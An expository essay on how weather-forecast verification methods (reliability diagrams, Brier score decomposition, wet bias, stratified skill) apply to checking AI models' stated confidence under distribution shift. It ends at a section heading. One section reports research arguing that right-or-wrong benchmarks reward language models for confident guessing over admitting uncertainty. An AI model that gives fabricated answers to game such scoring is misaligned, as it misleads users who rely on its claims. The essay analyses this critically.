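# What weather forecast verification teaches about AI confidence under distribution shift

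## How weather services check their probabilities, and what AI confidence is

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists were arguing about how to do it in the nineteenth century, and since the 1950s they have done it for forecasts given as probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain. An AI model that answers a legal question or reads an X-ray can also give a probability that its answer is correct, which AI researchers call the model's confidence. Developers check it on one set of cases, but users then rely on it in other cases, which may differ from the first in ways nobody has measured. Weather services have faced a similar problem for decades, because their track record comes from past weather and they have to forecast weather that may not resemble it.

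People in both fields first want such numbers to be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should come true. Meteorologists call this reliability.

### What a probability of rain is a probability of

We can check a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain" only if we know which event, place and period it refers to. *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, a public explainer from the US National Weather Service, defines the event as at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow, the place as any given point in the forecast area, and the period as a stated stretch of 1 to 12 hours. So 20% means a one-in-five chance that a particular spot gets at least that much during that period. The percentage doesn't measure how hard or how long it will rain.

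The chance of rain in a forecast is the chance at a given point, not the chance of rain somewhere in the city, which can be higher. Suppose a city has two rain gauges and each has a 50% chance of getting wet. The chance that at least one gets wet is 50% if showers always hit both gauges or neither, but 100% if they always hit exactly one.

Profess
ional forecasters have confused these quantities too. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) cites a survey of almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters in which only 40.1% preferred the official definition. Another 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 14.5% preferred the share of the area that would get wet. Two forecasters who expected the same weather could therefore issue different numbers, and a check against one gauge would make one of them look worse even though their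 meteorological judgment was the same.

Even when the event is clearly defined, a single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. In *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a set of training slides from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, Ebert (2007) asks whether a 10% chance of rain was a good forecast if it then rained. That one day can't settle the question, because a 10% forecast means that it rains on one such day in ten.

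A large set is another matter. Take a thousand forecasts of 70%. If they are calibrated and the occasions are independent, rain should fall on about 700 of them, and the count will land between roughly 670 and 730 nineteen times in twenty. A count of 600 would be very strong evidence against the forecaster. Ten forecasts settle much less: a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% ten times will still see five wet days or fewer in about 15% of such runs. (Wet days come in spells, so real forecasts are not independent, and a real thousand carries less information than this arithmetic suggests.)

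### How the practice arose

Forecasters who know how they will be scored can game the scoring system, and working out which forecast will score well is often easier than predicting the weather. To address this, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) proposed a score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and a forecaster does best on average by stating what he or she actually believes. Someone who states only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it will score worse for it. The paper also includes a table comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts, from which Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

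Winkler and Murphy date the first regular public probability forecasts to 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster, began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut. The government weather service had begun issuing them in Los Angeles by 1956 and in San Francisco by 1957, and it expanded them nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973) report in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that both forecasters and the public resisted the probabilities at first. Eight years after the nationwide expansion, Murphy and Winkler (1973) wrote in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* that meteorology was apparently still the only field that regularly gave the public probabilities.

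That made weather forecasters unusually good subjects for testing whether experts can accurately quantify their own uncertainty. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and Robert Winkler, of Indiana University's business school, ran several experiments in working forecast offices, and the one in St. Louis is the most instructive.

From November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters there filled in an extra form each time they were on public forecasting duty. They estimated the average chance of measurable rain at a point in the metropolitan area, the chance at each of five named gauges, the chance at one or more of twenty gauges, and the share of those twenty that would get wet. They did this for three successive twelve-hour periods on each of 257 occasions, making 771 sets of forecasts. Each form included the definitions, to prevent the confusion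 that the survey had found.

The forecasters did very well on the point probabilities. Their average forecast for a point in the area was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency, 22.7%. At four of the five named gauges the average forecast was within one point of the frequency, and at the fifth it was off by 3.5. They had not simply repeated the fifteen-year average for those months, which was only 18.4% at the official gauge. They erred toward caution, in that periods with a low stated probability were slightly drier than stated and periods with a high one were slightly wetter.

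The forecasters did badly at estimating the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Their forecasts averaged 24.0%, but at least one gauge recorded rain in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the 771 sets, the forecaster gave the whole area a lower chance than one of the points inside it, which is logically inconsistent. The same people, using the same charts on the same shifts, had a good record on point probabilities, but it did not carry over to a question that looks nearly identical. A likely reason, though the experiment cannot prove it, is that they issued point probabilities for a living and rarely had to think about area ones.

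Winkler and Murphy were careful not to overgeneralize from the good result. St. Louis has no mountains or coast to make one suburb wetter than another, and winter rain tends to fall on a whole city or miss it. In 77.7% of the periods, either all twenty gauges recorded precipitation or none did. Also, five of the fourteen forecasters made 83% of the forecasts.

A second experiment, in Denver, dealt with temperature. Murphy and Winkler had two forecasters name a range that should contain the next high or low with 50% probability, and another with 75%. The temperature fell inside these ranges 45% and 73% of the time, close to the stated probabilities. Two other forecasters worked with ranges of fixed width and had to assign a probability to each. For ranges of 5°F they gave 60% on average and were right 46% of the time. For 9°F they gave 80% on average and were right 66% of the time. With only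 two people in each group, the difference could come from the forecasters themselves, but it fits the suspicion that how one asks for a probability affects how good the answer is.

With results from both the operational programme and the experiments, Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters can produce calibrated probabilities for rain and temperature. Their conclusion is about people who made such forecasts every day and soon saw the outcomes.

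### The routine today

A modern weather service issues a timestamped forecast, archives it, and later pairs it with an observation. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), the agency's standing instruction, defines verification as this matching of warnings, watches and forecasts with the corresponding observations. Most observations come from instruments, but human spotters report events such as tornadoes and flash floods that would otherwise go unreported. Because the service archives each forecast before the outcome is known, nobody can change the forecast to fit the outcome.

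The agency does not use the scores to rate individual forecasters because, according to the instruction, no two forecasters face the same weather. Someone who worked through an easy month would look better than a colleague who had a harder one.

Most large weather centres now get their probabilities from an ensemble. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the share of runs in which the event occurs. Under World Meteorological Organization rules, centres exchange standard scores for these systems every month. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) sets out the details for the thirteen centres it lists. Each centre uploads tables in a common format, with separate results for the northern hemisphere, the southern hemisphere and the tropics. The scores are calculated from the raw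 ensemble, before any statistical correction by the centre.

A sample table in that guideline shows why forecast probabilities need checking. It covers one-day forecasts of unusually high air pressure over the northern hemisphere in October 2003, from an ensemble of 25 runs. When all 25 runs predicted the event, it happened 97% of the time. When 12 of the 25 (48%) predicted it, it happened only about 25% of the time. The share of runs that agree is useful, but forecasters have to check it against outcomes before reading it as a probability.

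Weather services publish much of their forecast verification. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts continually monitors its forecasts, posts the statistics on its website and presents a yearly evaluation to a committee of its member states. The 2025 report also includes unflattering results, such as the finding that the centre does not generally lead its rivals in forecasting surface weather.

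### How to read a reliability diagram

The standard picture of calibration is the reliability diagram, a plot of observed frequency against stated probability. To make one, group the forecasts by the probability they gave, count how often the event followed in each group, and plot one point per group. Ebert gives the counts for 346 one-day rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, in 2003. Pooling the eleven original groups into five gives this table:

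| Stated probability | Average stated | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5% | 101 | 2 | 2% |
| 20–30% | 24% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 63 | 18 | 29% |
| 70–80% | 74% | 58 | 32 | 55% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 24 | 19 | 79% |

Each row becomes a point, with the second column on the horizontal axis and the last on the vertical. Perfect calibration would put all five points on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Here all five lie below it, so the forecasts were too high in every row. They averaged 37%, but it rained on 23% of the days. Points above the diagonal would have meant the forecasts were too low.

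The observed frequency still climbs steadily from 2% to 79%. The forecasts separated wet days from dry ones well, and a resident of Tampere who had seen the table could have read "74%" as "a bit better than even" and been fairly accurate. If the points had formed a flat line at 23%, the base rate (how often the event happens overall), the forecasts would have been useless no matter how people read them.

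The third column matters as much as the last. In the middle row, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 32 wet days, give or take 4 or so, and the 18 observed are far outside that range. The bottom row has only 24 forecasts, so its 79% could easily be ten points off. Pooling also hides differences within a row. In the middle row, it rained on 36% of the days given a 50% chance of rain but on only 27% of the days given 60%. With 22 forecasts in each group, this reversal is probably chance. A single day can prove a forecast of 0% or 100% wrong. In the original table, it rained after one of the 46 forecasts of 0% and stayed dry after two of the 13 forecasts of 100%.

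### Where an AI model's confidence comes from

The same diagram works for an AI model if "it rained" becomes "the answer was correct". Someone must define "correct" as carefully as the Weather Service defines rain, with its threshold of 0.01 inch at a point, and say who or what grades the answers. This parallel is a small inference from the weather case. Deciding where the probability comes from is harder, because developers have three usual ways of getting one from a language model, a system that produces text piece by piece.

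One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it computes as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, typically a word or part of a word, that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. This works less well for longer answers, because multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording. A model that is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It is Paris" splits its probability between two versions of the same answer. Developers sometimes avoid this problem by having the model judge its finished answer and reading the probability it assigns to "true". Both methods require access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside users may not have.

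Another way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for an answer and a percentage. This works with any model that can follow the instruction. But the model generates the percentage as text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

The remaining way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 answers give the same year for a treaty, the confidence in that year is 70%. The result depends on how much randomness the tester allows and on who decides whether two differently worded answers are the same. Asking 20 times also takes twenty times as much computation as asking once. The method resembles a weather ensemble. In the Japanese sample table, 48% agreement went with a frequency of 25%, which is a reason to test such percentages before trusting them,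 although the table is evidence about a weather model and not about language models.

The three methods can each give a different number for the same answer from the same model. A figure for "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete without the method the tester used to obtain it, and a calibration result for one method can't be assumed to hold for the others. The example of the Denver forecasters suggests the same, though only by analogy.

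### Distribution shift

These checks measure how a system did on past cases, but people want to know how it will do on theirs. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases developers used to fit or test a system and the cases it is later used on. The difference may be in the mix of inputs, how often the outcome occurs, or how the inputs relate to the outcome.

The forecasters in the St. Louis experiment earned their good record on winter rain over flat country. That record is weak evidence about how reliable the same office's probabilities would be for a July thunderstorm, which can soak one suburb and miss the next. Similarly, suppose a developer tests a model's confidence on medical exam questions, written in English by specialists, each with one correct option. Patients then use the model in other languages, describe their symptoms badly and leave out important details. When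 the model gives a patient an answer with 80% confidence, the exam results can show how often answers at that confidence were correct on the exam. Someone would have to collect outcomes from patients to find out whether the same rate holds for them.

Weather services face that question whenever the season changes or a new model goes into operation, and they have developed ways to detect when events forecast at 80% no longer happen 80% of the time, and to correct the forecasts. It is less clear how much of this AI developers can adopt, because every weather forecast can be checked within days, while many of the questions people ask AI systems never get a confirmed answer.

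## Calibration, resolution and skill: what one score hides

If we check a model's answers against the truth and report only one number, we lose information, a problem familiar to meteorologists. Murphy and Wilks (1998), in *A case study of the use of statistical models in forecast verification*, objected that one score, or even a few, discards much of the information about how good a set of forecasts was. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the National Weather Service and the main local media, and found that no source was clearly the best.

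### What the terms mean

An invented example shows how calibration, resolution and skill differ. Four forecasters each give the chance of rain in one town for the same 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them.

- Ann says 20% every day.
- Ben says 60% on 20 days, and it rains on 12 of those. He says 10% on the other 80, and it rains on 8 of those.
- Cara picks out the same 20 days as Ben, but says 100% on those and 0% on the rest.
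- Dan also says 100% on 20 days and 0% on 80, but he draws the days from a hat. It rains on 4 of his 20 days and 16 of his 80.

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since it rained as often as they said it would. Cara isn't, because it rained on only 60% of the days she said rain was certain. But Ann never distinguishes one day from another, so her forecasts are useless to anyone who knows how often it rains in the town. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) make the same point about real services in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, where they explain that a forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated but not sharp.

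Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of cases given different probabilities. Ben's forecasts have some resolution, since it rained on 60% of the days in one group and 10% in the other. Cara's have as much as Ben's, because resolution depends on how she sorted the days, not on the probabilities she gave them. Dan's have none, since it rained on 20% of the days in both of his groups.

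Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities are from the base rate, regardless of what happens. Cara and Dan are as sharp as a forecaster can be. We can measure sharpness before we know any outcome, so sharpness alone doesn't show that a forecaster is good.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that come true than to cases that don't. It is similar to resolution, but to measure it we group the days by whether it rained, rather than by forecast, and then compare the forecasts for wet and dry days. Ben gave his higher probability on 12 of the 20 wet days but only 8 of the 80 dry ones.

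Skill is improvement over a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate. In this example it means doing better than Ann.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Ben's Brier score is the average of his squared errors, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. His 12 wet days at 60% add 0.16 each to the total, and his 8 dry ones add 0.36 each. His 8 wet days at 10% add 0.81 each, and his 72 dry ones add 0.01 each. The total is 12 over 100 days, which gives a score of 0.12.

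In 1973 Allan Murphy, one of the two researchers behind the St. Louis experiment, published a way to split the score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the terms, group the forecasts by stated probability.

- Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all forecasts. Despite its name, it is a penalty, and zero is perfect.
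- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. More is better, so it comes off the score.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It measures how hard the cases were, and the forecaster can do nothing about it.

The split is exact when every forecast in a group states the same probability, and approximate when a group covers a range.

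The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecaster. If the reference always states the base rate, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, so skill equals resolution minus reliability, all divided by uncertainty. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, the reference gets zero, and anyone who does worse than the reference gets a negative score.

The uncertainty term is 0.16 for all four forecasters. The table also includes ECE and AUROC, two measures common in AI research.

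| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 25% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cara | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Dan | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 | −100% | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Ann and Cara have the same Brier score and the same skill, but they need different advice. Cara can tell higher-chance days from lower-chance ones, but she overstates her certainty. If she said 60% instead of 100%, and 10% instead of 0%, she would match Ben. Changing the labels can't help Ann, because she gives every day the same probability.

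Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across the bins. It measures the same thing as the reliability term, but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. It doesn't measure resolution, so Ann and Ben both get a perfect zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Cara's average forecast was 20% and it rained on 20% of days, so putting all her forecasts into one bin would give her an ECE of zero too.

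AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that came true received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case that didn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so Ben and Cara both score 0.75, and Ben's score wouldn't change if he divided all his probabilities by ten.

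### Skill in real rain forecasts

Bickel and colleagues computed these quantities for almost 13 million rain forecasts issued between November 2008 and October 2010 for 734 places in the United States. They compared the National Weather Service with two private companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. The National Weather Service's next-day forecasts had a skill of 47% from October to March and 36% from April to September. Its skill fell to 33% and 22% for forecasts three days ahead.

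Nearly all of that skill came from resolution, which was about ten times as large as the reliability penalty. Resolution shrank as the forecasts reached further ahead, while reliability hardly changed. We should expect this, because wet days are harder to tell from dry ones a week ahead, but a forecaster can stay calibrated by giving probabilities closer to the base rate.

By contrast, in the warm half of the year The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight days ahead varied more than those for the next day, so they were sharper, but their skill was −9%, compared with 33% for the next day. A viewer would have done better by assuming the average chance of rain. Human forecasters at the company rarely edited forecasts beyond six days ahead, so these came almost directly from its computers.

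The same data show why raw Brier scores can't be compared between different sets of cases. In next-day forecasts for the cool half of the year, CustomWeather had a worse Brier score than The Weather Channel (0.119 against 0.098) but slightly higher skill (44% against 42%). CustomWeather had the harder job because its forecasts covered 24-hour periods, about 31% of which had rain, while The Weather Channel's covered 12-hour periods, 22% of which had rain. Dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term corrects for this difference, although skill scores can also mislead when they pool places or seasons with different base rates.

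An AI developer who compares Brier scores from an easy test and a hard one faces the same problem. It comes from the arithmetic of the score, so it arises whether or not AI models resemble weather forecasts.

### A worked case: 87 open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to split an AI model's score into components. The researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that by its own estimate it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability on August 12, 2026, and then worked on them until September 1. The researchers removed eight problems that had been solved before the forecast and five that were badly worded. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

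| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351, an ECE of 0.513 and an AUROC of 0.714. They don't give Murphy's split, but it can be calculated from the table. In the lowest band, the gap between the stated chance and the solve rate is 0.525 minus 0.048, or 0.477, which squares to 0.228. That band holds 42 of the 87 problems, so it adds 0.110 to the reliability term. Repeating this for the other bands, and doing the matching calculation for resolution, gives the right-hand column below. The middle column shows the same calculation for the 346 Finnish rain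 forecasts in the previous section's table.

| | Rain in Tampere | Open conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 23% | 10% |
| Reliability | 0.022 | 0.267 |
| Resolution | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.179 | 0.093 |
| Brier score from these terms | 0.144 | 0.350 |
| Skill against the base rate | about 20% | about −280% |

(The conjectures come to 0.350 and not 0.351 because the stated chances vary a little within each band.)

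Both sets of forecasts were too high. In Tampere, the resolution was larger than the reliability penalty. For the conjectures, the reliability penalty was more than 25 times the resolution, and the model's squared error was nearly four times that of a constant 10% forecast.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody knew in August that the base rate would be 9 in 87. A weather service can take its reference from decades of records, but no such record existed for this model on these problems. A fairer reference is someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time. As Khaitan and colleagues point out, that person would have scored 0.25, which still beats the model. Any single figure from 0% to 61%, repeated for all 87 problems, would have beaten it.

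The model did better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician choosing where to start would have done better by following its ranking than by picking at random. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the numbers were useful for ranking problems but badly wrong as probabilities.

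The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than that for the overconfidence. About two-thirds of the resolution comes from the eight problems in the 80–89% band. Five groups of this size with no real difference between them would produce a resolution of about 0.004 by chance, which is a good part of the 0.010. The successes were also related, because one argument settled two of the nine problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5. Even if the ranking is real, perfect relabelling in hindsight would have raised the skill to only about 11%.

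The researchers had the model pick the problems and keep only those it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. This selection can't by itself explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time even if lower forecasts are discarded. However, the request for a full hundred such problems may have encouraged the model to round its chances up. The selection does affect the Brier score and AUROC. A wider list would have included problems that the model rated at 5% and then failed to solve, and both measures would probably have looked better.

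The study also covers one model in one field, and it doesn't report how much effort the model put into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that extra effort would explain some of its apparent ranking ability.

### Why honest probabilities score best

With the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, and two lines of algebra show why. Suppose someone believes that the chance of rain is *q* and states *p*. By that person's own lights, the Brier score will on average be

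*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the squared gap depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, and 0.25 from saying either 10% or 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. (Murphy's split comes from the same algebra. If *q* is the observed frequency in a group, the squared gap gives the reliability term, and the remainder, averaged over groups, is uncertainty minus resolution.)

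Proper scores, which give forecasters the best expected result when they report what they believe, are less common than one might expect. Suppose a weather office scored forecasts by the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%. Forecasters would do best by calling every day either certainly wet or certainly dry. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as describing the practice of ignoring uncertainty as "an extreme form of inconsistency".

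Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares about the score does best by reporting what they believe. The rule doesn't ensure that the belief is a good one, and it gives no incentive for honesty if the forecaster is working for some other reward.

### The wet bias

Commercial weather forecasters are also rewarded for attracting an audience. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers the company's forecasts for 42 American cities over 14 months in 2004–06. Of the 4,930 same-day forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain, only 5.5% were followed by rain. Forecasters call this exaggeration a wet bias.

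The usual explanation is that viewers don't complain about an unexpectedly fine day but resent an unexpectedly wet one. The statistician Nate Silver gives this account in an article excerpted in *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012). The article quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, as saying that if a forecast had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

The bias is well measured, but its cause is less certain. Suppose the penalty for an error grows with its square, and viewers mind an error on a wet day 4.3 times as much as the same error on a dry day. The best forecast would then be 20% when the real chance of rain was 5.5%, which matches the data. But the best forecast would also be 70% when the real chance was 35%, and Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. A general dislike of surprise rain therefore doesn't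 fit the data. The company may have raised only the low numbers, perhaps because viewers take 5% to mean that it won't rain.

Bickel and Kim suggest another cause, the editing software. The company's forecasters edited a description such as "partly cloudy" rather than the probabilities themselves, and a program then changed the probabilities as little as possible to match the new description. Since the program counted anything up to 29% as dry, it may have treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent. Both causes could have contributed.

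In any case the bias was not a fixed feature of the forecasts. For the next day in the warm half of the year, The Weather Channel's average forecast was 6.4 percentage points too high in 2004–06, but less than one point too high in the later data from Bickel and colleagues. In the cool half it went the other way, from 1.4 points too high to 3.2. The later study used many more places, so some of the change may be due to geography. Over the same period the National Weather Service erred toward dry weather. In the warm season its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 16%, and it rained 22% of the time. (Part of that gap may come from its practice of not displaying very low chances, which the researchers counted as 0%.)

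The Weather Channel more clearly put its audience before accuracy when it avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, believing that viewers would take it as an admission of ignorance. Where it rains on about 22% of days, a 50% forecast is informative because it is more than double the usual chance. Bickel and colleagues found that avoiding 50% made the forecasts worse.

### Right-or-wrong tests and guessing

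Most tests of language models don't score probabilities. A correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring teaches models to guess, which helps explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

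If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing has the higher average score at any chance above zero, so a model that abstains when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

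They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. At 90% confidence, the expected gain and expected loss from answering are both 0.9 points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is higher. This rewards a model for acting on its real confidence, but it is less demanding than the Brier score because the model's confidence only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

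Testing a finished model doesn't change it, just as checking a rain gauge doesn't change a forecast. In *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanied the paper, OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but do set the wrong incentives. Developers want to do well on the leading benchmarks, so they train and select models that do well on them, and those models guess.

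I find no gap in the arithmetic, but that answer depends on what developers do, and the paper argues for it without testing it.

Its closest thing to evidence is a chart showing that the confidence of GPT-4, a 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. That fits the argument, but reinforcement learning changes many things at once, so the chart can't show that right-or-wrong grading made the calibration worse.

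Kalai and colleagues expect that adding tests designed to catch hallucinations will achieve little while the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards still reward guesses, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored. They kept this view when the work appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

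The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess a birthday and add that it is only 5% sure. If the grader checks only the date, the percentage doesn't affect the model's score, whether or not it is accurate. Right-or-wrong grading would then leave stated confidence unchecked without necessarily raising it. The Weather Channel's audience, on the usual account, pushed its stated probabilities in a definite direction, so the likeness between wet bias and guessing (an inference that Kalai and colleagues don't draw) is limited. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with right-or-wrong rewards and the other with a proper score for its stated confidence, and compare their calibration on new questions.

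## Results by season, region and type of task

Meteorologists split their results into subsets called strata, such as winter forecasts for one region, and judge each separately. A single score for a whole country and year combines different seasons and climates, so it can hide the fact that a service forecasts well in one stratum and badly in another, which people in the second need to know. Pooling strata can also make forecasts look skilful when they have no skill in any stratum.

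### Two islands

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this with an imaginary planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. Forecasters can know only each island's climate and cannot predict its day-to-day weather. Daily maximum temperatures vary at random around a mean that is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

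Suppose the mean is one standard deviation above zero on the warm island and one below zero on the cold one. The event then happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% of days on the cold one, and the forecaster states each island's percentage every day. Like Ann in the previous section, who always stated the base rate, this forecaster has zero skill on each island.

When the two islands are pooled, the event happens on half of all days, so the reference forecast becomes 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.1335 (84% times 16%, using unrounded values), so the pooled skill is 1 − 0.1335/0.25, or about 47%. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island for a range of climates, and the reported skill kept rising as the difference between the two climates grew. When the difference was very large, any forecaster looked nearly perfect, which made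 it hard to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

Pooling also inflates AUROC. It is 0.5 on each island, as it was for Ann, because the forecast there never changes. It is 0.84 across both islands, because a random day with the event probably comes from the warm island and a random day without it probably comes from the cold one.

The remedy is to give each stratum its own reference. Hamill and Juras compute the skill on each island against that island's base rate and then average the results, which correctly gives zero here. They likewise compute AUROC separately for each island and average the values. Another solution is to forecast whether the day will be warmer than usual for that island, so that the base rate is the same everywhere. Hamill and Juras also advise first scoring a forecast of the local base rate, to check that the scoring method gives it no skill.

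Pooling can also give some strata too much weight. In a second experiment, forecasts had no skill on one island and considerable skill on the other. Hamill and Juras then made the second island's temperatures more variable, which made the event more common there. They measured skill with the equitable threat score, which counts hits in yes-or-no forecasts after removing those expected by luck. The pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, although the first island stayed at about zero and the second rose only from 0.42 to 0.53. A plain average of the two islands' scores would have ended at 0.27.

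The effect is also large in real data. The pooled score for 25 years of January and February rain forecasts in the United States was about 0.415. When Hamill and Juras grouped places into six classes by how often rain reached the threshold being forecast, then scored each class separately, the average score was about 0.28.

The error of a reference forecast can change with time as well as place. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, a 2026 study of Indian monsoon forecasts, a forecast of the usual climate had an error score of about 0.75 in 2004–2021 but about 0.5 in a more recent test period. A model could therefore look much better in the recent period without having improved.

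The same arithmetic applies to AI models, although the step from islands to school subjects is an inference. Suppose a test has equally many questions on two subjects, and a model gets 84% right in one and 16% in the other. If its stated confidence in each answer equals its accuracy in that subject, its pooled AUROC is 0.84, but within either subject its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The good pooled score comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the subjects. Such confidence can still help a company decide which questions to send to a human expert, for example, but it doesn't help a tax lawyer whose questions all come from the hard subject.

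### Errors that cancel

Pooling can also hide bad calibration. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to a large number of answers, and 70% of them are right in stratum A and 90% in stratum B. If the test has equal numbers from each, 80% are right overall and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If nine-tenths of the questions in use come from A, overall accuracy falls to 72% (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90%), even though the model's accuracy within each stratum is the same.

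Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a program to estimate the chance that an answer from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was correct, and adjusted it to be calibrated on each topic. On computer security questions where the program gave 70–80% confidence, the program's average confidence was 76.1% and Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 74.7%, so the program appeared well calibrated.

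When the reasoning the model wrote before answering considered several plausible answers, 50.0% of its final answers were right, compared with 90.6% when it didn't. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups. On a set of questions where the reasoning considered several plausible answers 90% of the time, accuracy would have fallen to about 54%, if the rates within each group had stayed the same.

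The hesitant group had only about 34 answers, and Fedorova and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the problem, so we shouldn't expect gaps this wide everywhere. But the pattern is more than luck. In their tests on four sets of questions, correcting confidence for both topic and features of the reasoning, rather than topic alone, lowered the Brier score on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0%.

### Why calibration within strata survives a change of mix

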